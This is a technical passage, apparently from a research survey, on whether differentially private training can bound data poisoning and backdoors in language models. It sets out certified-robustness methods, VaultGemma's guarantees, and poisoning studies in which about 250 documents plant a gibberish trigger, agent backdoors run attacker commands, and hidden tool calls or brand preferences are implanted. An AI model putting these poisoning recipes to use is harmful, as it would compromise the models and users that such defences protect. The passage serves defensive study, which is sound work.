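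The rate of slanted answers from a clean model is rarely near zero. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), which poisons training data to make a model praise or criticise a chosen topic, finds that the clean model already leans one way or the other. In product comparisons, the clean rate is even closer to 50%. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with small amounts of this text, to imitate an attacker who posts comments on public web pages. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

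Clean models preferred the attacker's choice in 51% to 57% of comparisons. For the largest model before instruction tuning, the share rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Ruling out the rise to 71.5% would require kε below 0.51. At ε = 1, the bound can't rule it out even with one poisoned document, because it allows a share of up to 82.5%. Instruction tuning on clean data gave more protection in this case. After it, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in about 54% to 55% of comparisons for the two higher amounts of poison, against 51.3% for its clean counterpart.

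*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tunes two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, and measures how often they show a planted persona named Michael. Without poison, the average rate was at most 4.9%. With 600 poisoned examples, it was at most 8.3% when the training data included up to 1,000 clean examples, but reached 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma when it included 20,000. Runs with more clean data also took more training steps, which may account for part of the rise.

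The type of clean data mattered too. When it consisted of general instructions, the models almost never showed the persona. A developer who measured behaviour on one trusted dataset could therefore misjudge how a model would behave after training on another.

None of these models was trained with differential privacy, but their results show how strong a guarantee would need to be to rule out such changes. The table gives the smallest kε at which pure differential privacy allows each change. The first row is a hypothetical backdoor.

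| Behaviour | Before poisoning | After poisoning | Smallest kε that allows it | Minimum k at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a random trigger | 1 in a million | 99% | 13.8 | 14 |
| Persona in *Homeopathic Learning* | 4.9% | 77.3% | 2.8 | 3 |
| Brand preference in Graf and colleagues | 52.5% | 71.5% | 0.51 | 1 |

To exclude the change in the second row with 600 poisoned examples, ε would have to be below about 0.0046 per example.

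The bound therefore protects better against a behaviour that a clean model almost never shows than against a common one, though much less than the behaviour's rarity might suggest. Common behaviours can also be more useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues planted product preferences and false facts without any trigger, so the poisoning could affect anyone who asked about the topic. They note that companies have a financial interest in making chatbots recommend their products.

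## A limited shift compared with a certified answer

At kε = 3, the k-document bound still allows an attacker to raise the probability of a behaviour from 0.1% in the clean model to about 2%. A stronger guarantee is possible for a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. If one label is far enough ahead of the others, a limited shift in the probabilities cannot change the classifier's answer.

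### When the leading label must stay in front

Suppose a developer uses pure differential privacy to train a classifier that sorts emails by topic. For each email, the system outputs the label with the highest probability, averaged over training runs. Let pA be that label's average probability for one email, and pB the runner-up's.

An attacker who alters k examples can lower pA to no less than exp(−kε)·pA, and can raise pB to no more than exp(kε)·pB. Every other label starts at or below pB, so the same upper limit covers it. Label A therefore stays in front as long as

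exp(−kε) · pA > exp(kε) · pB,

which rearranges to

k < (1/2ε) · ln(pA/pB).

The 2 is there because the attacker may be able to lower the leader's probability and raise the runner-up's at the same time. If pA is 90% and pB is 5%, the ratio is 18 and its logarithm is 2.89. The label is safe against 14 altered examples at ε = 0.1, but only one at ε = 1.

This rule is somewhat pessimistic. Applying the bound to the event "the label is not A" shows that poisoning cannot push the probability of A below 1 − exp(kε)·(1 − pA). A therefore leads as long as exp(kε) is below 1/(1 − pA + pB), which raises the number of tolerable poisoned examples at ε = 0.1 from 14 to 18.

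Xie and colleagues prove a version of the simple rule for δ above zero. Writing c for δ/(exp(ε) − 1), their condition is

k < (1/2ε) · ln((pA + c)/(pB + c)).

Adding the same amount to both probabilities brings their ratio closer to 1. With δ = 0.0029, a value used in training across 200 users, the limit in the example falls from 14 altered users to 12. Even if every training run gave label A a probability of 100%, this formula would certify the answer against only 18 altered users. Pure differential privacy would then put no limit on that number.

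A smaller ε raises the limit directly, but it also requires more noise, which usually makes the classifier less confident and brings pA and pB closer together. The smallest ε therefore may not give the strongest certificate.

The certificate is more practical than the bound for rare behaviours, which requires the behaviour's probability after training on clean data. Developers can seldom measure that probability. Because differential privacy holds in both directions, they can instead estimate pA and pB from the data they actually received. If A's lead is large enough for k changes, training without the attacker's k changes would have produced the same label. The developer still needs a limit on k, but doesn't need a clean dataset.

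### Many models for one answer

The certified label depends on averages over training runs, so one trained model may give a different label. Xie and colleagues estimate the averages by training 1,000 models and account for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound. At 95% confidence, each of the two averages could be off by up to 4.3 percentage points. Measured averages of 90% and 5% might really be 85.7% and 9.3%, which lowers the limit at ε = 0.1 from 14 poisoned examples to 11.

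To give users the certified label, the developer also has to run all 1,000 models on every input. Training that many models weakens privacy, since each training run uses the data again. By the basic rule for adding up privacy losses, releasing 1,000 models with ε = 0.1 each gives a total ε of 100, which offers almost no privacy protection to the people in the data. The poisoning certificate still uses ε = 0.1, because the average over training runs obeys the same inequality as a single run.

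*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to combine the models. The developer can average their scores or count how many models rank each label first. Suppose every model gives A a score of 60% and B a score of 40%. The ratio of the averages is only 1.5, which at ε = 0.1 certifies the answer against two altered examples. If the developer counts first choices instead, A wins unanimously. With 1,000 models, the developer can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of training runs would produce a model that ranks B first, and the certificate covers 29 altered examples.

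### Why this fails for open text

Every possible answer from a language model could count as a label, but there are far too many, and even the most likely one usually has a small probability. If each token of a 50-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5%. A near-copy with one word changed might be half as likely. That ratio of 2 would certify the leading answer against three altered training examples at ε = 0.1 and against none at ε = 1. Even if the leading answer were certified, someone who samples a single answer would rarely see it.

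Many changes to a text are also harmless. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, compare two sets of cleaning instructions, one beginning with "You" and the other with "To". The first word doesn't affect safety, but it matters that one set recommends mixing bleach with water and the other recommends mixing it with ammonia. In a laboratory procedure, though, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 might matter a great deal.

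A developer could sort all answers into two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and certify which label is more likely. Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful after clean training. Pure differential privacy guarantees that "harmless" stays more likely until exp(kε) reaches 500, or kε is about 6.2. Just below that threshold, nearly half the answers that users sample could be harmful. The certificate would be correct but of little use to those users, who would learn much more from the limit on the probability of a harmful answer.

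### Stability, validity and a ceiling

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees for generated text. Both hold for every dataset an attacker could produce by making at most k changes to the original.

- **Stability** means that no such dataset changes any token of the answer to a given prompt.
- **Validity** means that no such dataset leads the model to give an answer from a specified harmful set.

An attacker may be able to change an answer's wording without making it harmful, so an answer can be valid without being stable. Validity can therefore hold for a larger k than stability can. The differential privacy bound instead limits the probability that the model's output falls in the harmful set.

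| Guarantee | What holds after up to k changes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Every certified token stays the same | Changes to later tokens |
| Validity | No answer from the harmful set appears | Harmful answers outside the set |
| Ceiling from differential privacy | The harmful set's probability stays below a stated limit | Occasional harmful answers, or an unlucky training run |

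Certified validity is the stronger guarantee for up to k poisoned training examples, because it rules out the harmful answers completely. Beyond k there is no guarantee, whereas the differential privacy ceiling on the probability of a harmful answer rises gradually until it reaches 100%. The ceiling also applies to a single model that samples its answers, with no voting.

The ceiling and the certificate also cover different harmful outputs. The ceiling applies to any set of texts, including "all answers that contain working malware", though the developer needs a value for the set's clean probability. Ghitu and Wicker's procedure checks a specific harmful sentence, one token at a time. It gives the model the prompt and the beginning of the sentence, then calculates how many changes to the training data an attacker would need in order to make the model produce the next token. The certificate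 does not cover a paraphrase, or the same sentence after a different opening.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Ghitu and Wicker obtain their certificates without differential privacy. They build on Deep Partition Aggregation, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the answer. An altered example can affect only the model trained on its part, though in the worst case it controls that model's vote. *Run-Off Election* (2023) classifies certificates from Deep Partition Aggregation as deterministic, unlike stochastic certificates from related methods.

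Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, with 12 votes for "water", eight for "soap" and none for "ammonia". "Water" is stable against one altered example, which can only narrow the vote to 11 to 9, but two can produce a tie. For "ammonia" to win outright, the attacker has to control eight models, taking seven votes from "water" and one from "soap". Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this kind of minimum for a chosen harmful word. For longer texts, the models vote on each token before any of them continues, so they all have the same preceding text.

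The strongest results are for an assistant that chooses which software tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system issue a different valid tool call. For comparison, with 249 poisoned examples, a pure differential privacy bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below 100% only if ε is below about 0.055.

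The system chose the right tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certificate guarantees only that a limited amount of poisoned fine-tuning data can't change the system's choice, so a wrong choice can be certified too. It doesn't cover a backdoor already in the shared base model, which could control all 500 votes.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Enough parallel hardware could bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but each answer would cost much more. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of examples an attacker needs fell to 163.

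Free text was much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker trained three chat models on human preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. In the best-performing version, the models vote twice on each token, first among all tokens and then between the top two. On average, this version certified the first eight tokens of an answer as stable against one altered example, and about one token against nine. The method certified validity for longer, excluding a given harmful answer for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one altered example and eight or nine tokens against nine examples.

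Voting on whole phrases saves time because the models don't have to synchronize after every token. But as the phrases get longer, the models' wordings differ and the votes split. Voting therefore protects text best when the models have little freedom in how they word it. In tests with five-token phrases, for example, later phrases were more robust than earlier ones because the models often gave the same stock refusal.

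Ghitu and Wicker also tested an actual attack, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that ending a prompt with "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In the cases they highlight, voting cut the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. With so much poison, all 20 parts of the data probably contained some, so the certificates could not have guaranteed this result. Each voting model also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so lighter training may explain some of the improvement.

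### Changing the training data and the input together

The ceiling and the voting certificates both compare answers to the same prompt, so they exclude any effect the trigger has on a cleanly trained model. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) includes that effect. It compares a classifier's label for the triggered input after poisoned training with its label for the original input after clean training.

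With noise in both the training and the input, the method treats training and classification as a single random procedure and calculates the smallest δ for every ε. This curve, δ(ε), is the procedure's privacy profile. Let pA and pB be the averages for the top two labels, taken over both kinds of noise. The label cannot change if

max over ε of [exp(−ε) · (pA − δ(ε))] + max over ε of [exp(−ε) · (1 − pB − δ(ε))] > 1.

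The first term is a lower limit on A's probability after the attack. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives a valid limit for each ε, and the term is the highest of these. The second term is the same kind of limit for the event "the label is not B". If the two add up to more than 1, A must still be more likely than B. The values of ε may differ between the terms and may be negative, and negative values give the limits that come from opposite events. The condition must hold for every way of dividing the k changes into additions and removals.

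Under a Gaussian approximation, the altered training examples and the trigger count toward the same limit. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 50,000 training images, batches of 128, a noise level of 3 and eight passes over the data, which gives a μ of about 0.048 per altered example. If the attacker alters k examples and the trigger shifts the input by r standard deviations of the input noise, the combined parameter is √((kμ)² + r²). With pA = 90% and pB = 5%, this parameter has to stay below 1.46 for the answer to be certified.

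| Size of the trigger (r) | Altered training examples covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 28 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 1.5 | none, even with clean training data |

Ordinary backdoor triggers can be far larger than this. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, a white square three pixels wide on a black background shifts the image by a distance of 3. One of the MNIST experiments used input noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so r would be 15. The certificate suits faint changes spread across an image better than a visible patch in the corner.

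The framework can also combine input noise with Deep Partition Aggregation. With N parts and R altered examples, the combined profile is R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_input(ε), where δ_input is the profile of the input noise alone. Without a trigger or input noise, the condition becomes pA − pB > 2R/N. With 100 parts, and pA and pB again at 90% and 5%, the condition holds for up to 42 altered examples, although models that each see only 1% of the data may not reach 90%.

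*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* measures certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and whose labels provably cannot change. For poisoning alone, its exact accounting for DP-SGD certified higher accuracy than an approach based on Rényi divergence. Certified accuracy fell with more passes over the data, since each pass gives the altered examples more chances to influence the model. All the classifiers started from a network trained on ImageNet photos, and the certificates do not cover poison in those photos.

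The Rényi approach comes from Liu and colleagues, who reported certificates covering more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods. Their bound underestimated how far a group of k altered examples can shift the sum of gradients. The corrected formula divides the noise level by k to account for the full shift.

With the CIFAR-10 settings and ten added examples, the exact Rényi divergence of order 2 for one training step is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues' formula gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly too low to be a valid limit. With 100 added examples, the formula's value is about a quarter too low. The corrected formula gives a valid limit, but for ten examples that limit is 3.8, about 50,000 times the exact value. Exact accounting is therefore needed for a certificate that is both valid and useful.

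Extending the joint certificate to language models would require changes to the method as well as more compute. A developer can add a little Gaussian noise to pixel values but not to words, so text would need another form of randomness, such as deleting or replacing words at random. The framework permits any random step whose privacy profile is known, but the noise would have to hide the trigger without destroying the user's request, and an attacker can make a text trigger as long as the prompt allows. The output would also have to be a label or some other short choice with a clear winner.

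## What privately trained language models guarantee against realistic attacks

Voting certificates cover only a few tokens of free text, so for longer answers a developer has to rely on the upper bound from differential privacy. That bound depends on ε, δ and the privacy unit. Google has published all three for VaultGemma, along with the main training settings, so anyone can calculate the model's bound for an attacker with k poisoned examples.

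VaultGemma, released in September 2025, still seems to be the leading example of a language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented it as proof that private training works at production scale. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also used it as their privately pretrained model in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

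### What counts as one example

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. According to *VaultGemma*, Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, and the guarantee applies to the resulting sequences. One document published by an attacker can therefore count several times towards k. For example, a page of 10,000 words fills about 13 sequences.

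Repetition raises k further. Google sampled some sources more heavily than others, so one document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. Each copy counts separately, so an article that spans two sequences could count as 14 privacy units if it came from a heavily sampled source.

Packing can also change sequences that contain none of the attacker's text. Suppose a program joins all documents end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens. Inserting one document then shifts where the later documents are cut, which changes many sequences even though the words in those documents stay the same. A guarantee that applies only after packing does not cover this effect. A developer can avoid it by splitting each document separately, which leaves some sequences partly empty.

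According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the guarantee means that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model responds essentially as if it had not been trained on that fact. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. The same applies to a planted association, so an attacker has good reason to repeat it across many documents.

If the privacy unit were a document, making a document longer or copying it would not raise k. The developer would have to limit the combined influence of all sequences and copies from one document. A user-level guarantee, like the one Chua and colleagues gave each Enron sender, covers everything one person contributes. A developer can derive a user-level guarantee from a sequence-level one by capping each user's sequences, but the result may be weak. At ε = 2 per sequence, a cap of seven gives ε = 14 per user,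 which allows a factor of about 1.2 million.

User-level guarantees are more useful against poisoning when accounts are expensive. *Differential privacy and data poisoning* gives the example of a single user who rates every film badly except one. A user-level guarantee treats all those ratings as one change, so the attacker needs more accounts to raise k. If each verified account costs $20, raising k from 10 to 250 costs $4,800. With a document-level guarantee, the same attacker could post 240 more documents from an existing account for almost nothing.

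Text from the open web is rarely linked to user accounts. Google says that user-level privacy would be a better choice where data maps clearly to users, but VaultGemma's training mixture has no such mapping. Even emails can be hard to assign to a single user. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) trained on Enron emails with a user-level guarantee and left out received emails, forwarded messages and duplicated threads, because these can have several authors. If ten colleagues quote a poisoned message in their replies, removing the attacker's account does not remove all of the message's text.

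### VaultGemma's bound for a few sequences

The table evaluates the k-example bound at VaultGemma's ε and δ. The second column gives the additive term, which applies to every behaviour, however rare.

| Poisoned sequences (k) | Additive term | Ceiling if p₀ is 1 in a trillion | Ceiling if p₀ is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001% | 0.00000001% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.00004% | 0.00004% | 2.2% |
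| 6 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.84% | 0.88% | over 100% |
| 12 | 46% | 48% | over 100% |
| 13 | over 100% | over 100% | over 100% |

The guarantee is strong against one poisoned sequence and still useful against five. With 13 or more, which one long page can supply, it places no limit on any behaviour, even one that a clean model never shows.

These figures assume that each poisoned sequence replaces a blank one. Overwriting a clean sequence counts as two changes under VaultGemma's accounting rule, so the bound no longer limits any behaviour once seven sequences are overwritten.

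VaultGemma's δ is tiny, but still slightly larger than 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences. Its 13 trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is about 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹. Dwork and Roth warn about values of δ in this range. DP-SGD does not publish a random training sequence in full, but the published ε and δ alone would not rule that out.

Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some memorisation. The result suggests that VaultGemma protects individual sequences well in practice, but it provides little evidence about protection against 250 documents that all teach the same response to a trigger.

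### How many documents attacks have needed

The most relevant evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents three times.

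Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

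The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. Training on over 20 times as much clean text did not protect the larger model.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples this attack needed.

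The pretraining experiments used low-stakes behaviours, partly because researchers can measure gibberish and language switching before a model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive training as an assistant, although Zhang and colleagues had found that a gibberish backdoor can survive it. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining.

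Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted the harder task of making an assistant that operates a computer run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then gave the models a full course of clean training as agents. The table shows how often the final model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt, using the more effective of their two ways of writing the poison.

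| Poisoned documents | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0% in every run |
| 2,500 | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% to 20.8% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data), largest model | 10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the trigger |

All runs with 50,000 documents or fewer used a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little. The 92.7% figure also overstates the risk from a single answer, because it counts even one success in 32 attempts. The success rate per attempt was 50.9%, and the basic differential privacy bound limits this kind of probability.

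*SilentCall* (2026) also studied an agent, but poisoned the fine-tuning data to produce hidden tool calls. Across 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. As Souly and colleagues also found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

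The bound counts only the poisoned documents that reach training. If an attacker posts 250 documents, the web crawler may miss some and the developer's filters may remove others. Graf and colleagues developed an analysis called HalfLife to estimate how much planted content survives both steps. The attacker may therefore have to post many more than k documents to get k into training, which makes the attack harder but doesn't change the bound.

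None of these attacks targeted a privately trained model, so 250 documents is not a measured threshold for VaultGemma. Clipping and noise might raise the threshold considerably. VaultGemma's dataset is also 50 times as large as the largest in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and its training passed over that data about four times. A vacuous bound means that the guarantee does not rule out an attack with 250 documents, but it is not evidence that such an attack would work.

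### What covering 250 documents would take

Suppose a developer wants to keep a one-in-a-million behaviour below 1% against 250 poisoned units. That allows an increase by a factor of 10,000. Under pure differential privacy, ε must be at most

ln(10,000)/250 ≈ 0.037.

VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is 54 times as large as 0.037. Its δ would be small enough at that lower ε, because the additive term for 250 units would be about 0.003%.

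This calculation treats each document as one unit. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. A document of that length, starting at a random point in a stream of 1,024-token sequences, overlaps about 2.6 sequences on average. The 250 documents would count as roughly 660 sequences, and ε per sequence would have to be about 0.014. If the training mixture repeated some of the documents, ε would have to be lower still. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, about 200 tokens, so most would fit in one sequence.

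A single pair of ε and δ exaggerates how fast DP-SGD's protection weakens, so Gaussian accounting should give a fairer picture. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) provides an approximation for a full training run:

μ ≈ (B/n) · √(T · (exp(1/σ²) − 1)).

Here B is the batch size, n the number of examples, T the number of steps and σ the noise level. VaultGemma used an average batch of 517,989 sequences, 100,000 steps and a noise level of 0.614. With 12.7 billion sequences, each has a probability q of about 1 in 24,500 of being in any given batch. The formula gives a μ of about 0.047 per sequence. The simpler formula q·√T/σ gives 0.021, but it is accurate only when the noise is larger.

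For a behaviour with a clean probability of one in a million, the approximate ceilings are as follows.

| Poisoned sequences | kμ | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.6 | 0.002% |
| 25 | 1.2 | 0.02% |
| 50 | 2.3 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 4.7 | 47% |
| 250 | 11.7 | nearly 100% |

On this estimate, the guarantee might still limit the effect of a few dozen poisoned sequences, whereas the published pair becomes vacuous at 13. Fifty sequences correspond to about 19 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The guarantee offers no practical protection against 250 sequences.

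The estimate is probably too optimistic. A μ of 0.047 would imply an ε of about 0.26 at VaultGemma's published δ, but Google's more exact accounting gives 2.0. The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which describes the total of many small privacy losses well but can miss rare large ones. VaultGemma's training is prone to such losses because it adds little noise at each step. A full-length gradient shifts the sum by about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise, and much of the protection comes from the fact that each sequence is absent from nearly every batch. With more poisoned sequences, some batches will contain two or more, which the approximation may handle even less well.

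An exact calculation is possible. Ganesh's method for groups requires mixtures of bell curves, and he notes that Google's open-source accounting library already supports them. Google used the same library for VaultGemma. The calculation would need a small adjustment because VaultGemma pads or cuts its randomly sampled batches to a fixed size.

The Gaussian formula also gives a rough estimate of how much noise stronger protection would require. Keeping the same behaviour below 1% against 250 sequences requires a μ of about 0.0097, a fifth of VaultGemma's. With the same batches and steps, the noise level would have to rise from 0.61 to about 1.5, or to about 3.6 for 660 sequences.

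Larger batches can make up for only part of this. In Google's experiments, the quality of a model of a given size after a given number of steps depended mostly on the ratio of noise to batch size. A developer could therefore double both and expect similar quality. But by the Gaussian formula, increasing both together would never bring μ below about 0.021, and at that value 250 poisoned sequences could still raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to about 69%.

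Training on more data would help more. With the same batch size, number of steps and noise, a dataset about five times as large would lower μ to the required level. That dataset would contain more than 60 trillion tokens, and a crawl of that size would also give attackers more places to plant documents.

### The cost in capability

Even VaultGemma's modest guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy. Google compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests.

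| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The largest gap between the privately trained VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is in general knowledge, where Gemma 3 answers more than three times as many questions correctly. Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier, but VaultGemma scores well below GPT-2 on the HellaSwag benchmark.

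The comparison with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 belongs to a newer generation. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which has the same mixture of training data but about twice as many parameters. They asked both models to write encyclopedia articles and used an automated method to measure the share of claims that were correct. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on AI articles and 39.5% on science articles, while Gemma 2 scored 49.4% and 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science articles, even though Wikipedia's articles on those subjects all appeared after its training data was collected.

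Some of the loss follows directly from the guarantee, since a model can learn little from any few sequences, whether poisoned or honest. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts. At an ε of 13 or less, the model failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. Those datasets were tiny, and DP-SGD works much better with VaultGemma's batches of half a million sequences, so the numbers do not apply at that scale. But the results show that when the noise is too large for the dataset, the limit on learning rare information can extend to fairly common information.

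Private training also used far more computing power than a model of this size normally needs. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. A model with a billion parameters would use about 20 billion tokens under the rule that Souly and colleagues followed.

### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Many developers avoid most of this burden by taking an ordinary pretrained model and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020), an early example, found that fine-tuning a public model made private language modelling practical, and described the result as private "with respect to our tuning dataset". Google now promotes a similar approach. The workflow in Sinha's talk fine-tunes Gemma models privately, with the stated aim of protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction attacks.

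The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, which is a serious gap against poisoning. It compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model. If an attacker has poisoned the pretraining data, the clean probability in the bound is that of a model pretrained on poisoned data and then fine-tuned on clean data.

Suppose an ordinary pretrained model has a backdoor that works 90% of the time, and clean private fine-tuning reduces this to 60%. The fine-tuning guarantee holds with k = 0. It limits how far poisoned fine-tuning examples could move the 60%, but it does not limit the gap between 60% and the rate for a model without the backdoor.

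Fine-tuning may remove the backdoor anyway, but the developer cannot count on it. Hu and colleagues found that some pretraining backdoors survive a full course of later clean training. That training was not private, and private training also limits the effect of each corrective example. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not significantly disturb what a model had learned in pretraining. This helps preserve useful knowledge, but gives little reason to expect private fine-tuning to erase a backdoor.

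The privacy guarantee does not cover public pretraining data, which is by far the larger part of the training data and usually comes from the open web, where strangers can add to it. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* reports that a better choice of public pretraining data lowered perplexity on the private emails by about 13% at ε = 1, so developers have good reason to draw on a wide range of public sources.

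A developer who wants to protect both pretraining and fine-tuning can start from a privately pretrained model. According to Google's *VaultGemma model card*, others can fine-tune VaultGemma to follow instructions. Its pretraining guarantee remains valid if the fine-tuning data is separate and the attacker has not touched it. If the attacker may have poisoned both datasets, the fine-tuning must be private too. Under pure differential privacy, k₁ poisoned examples in pretraining and k₂ in fine-tuning can then multiply a behaviour's probability by at most exp(k₁ε₁ + k₂ε₂). With three poisoned pretraining sequences at ε₁ = 2 and four poisoned fine-tuning examples at ε₂ = 1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000.

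## Experiments on private training as a defence

The k-document bound covers the most damaging poison possible, so private training might resist real attacks much better than the bound guarantees. Researchers have reported this, but they have also reported cases where the noise damaged a model so much that ordinary training would have been safer.

### How close attacks come to the bound

Ma and colleagues attacked two simple ways of training a linear model privately. Output perturbation trains the model normally and then adds noise to its parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises. The attacker chooses k training examples and adjusts them step by step to bring the trained model closer to the attacker's goal, on average over the noise.

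With enough altered examples, the attack worked on both. In one test, which used the medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients and a classifier with ε = 0.1, the attack pushed the classifier towards labelling a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal. In another, with ε = 1, the attacker altered 100 of 1,598 wine ratings and pulled the predicted quality of a bad wine towards a high score.

The attacks still did much less damage than the theorem allows. In a synthetic example with 317 data points and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to move the model's parameters close to a chosen target, and the attacker's loss was half the squared distance from it. The expected loss was 3.43 when the attacker altered ten points and 1.20 when the attacker altered all 317. With all 317 altered, the theorem would allow the loss to fall to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its value on clean data.

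Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because their attack is too weak, or because the bound is too loose, since it ignores how the learner works. Looseness must account for some of the gap in this example, because the noise scatters the trained parameters and keeps their average squared distance from any target well above zero, whatever the data contain. With 100 altered points, the attack came closer to the bound as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, which fits this explanation, since a larger ε means less scatter.

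### Poisoning as a way to measure ε

Stronger attacks can show how much of the gap between the guaranteed limit and the measured effect of poisoning is real protection. Under pure differential privacy, if k poisoned examples multiply the probability of some event by R, then ε is at least ln(R)/k. Researchers can compare this measured lower limit with the guaranteed ε.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* applies this idea to DP-SGD. The researchers trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, and chose the test that best told the two groups apart. They then trained another 500 of each and counted how many passed the test, correcting for sampling error at 99% confidence. Even if the test separated the two groups perfectly, 500 runs of each could not establish an ε above 4.54.

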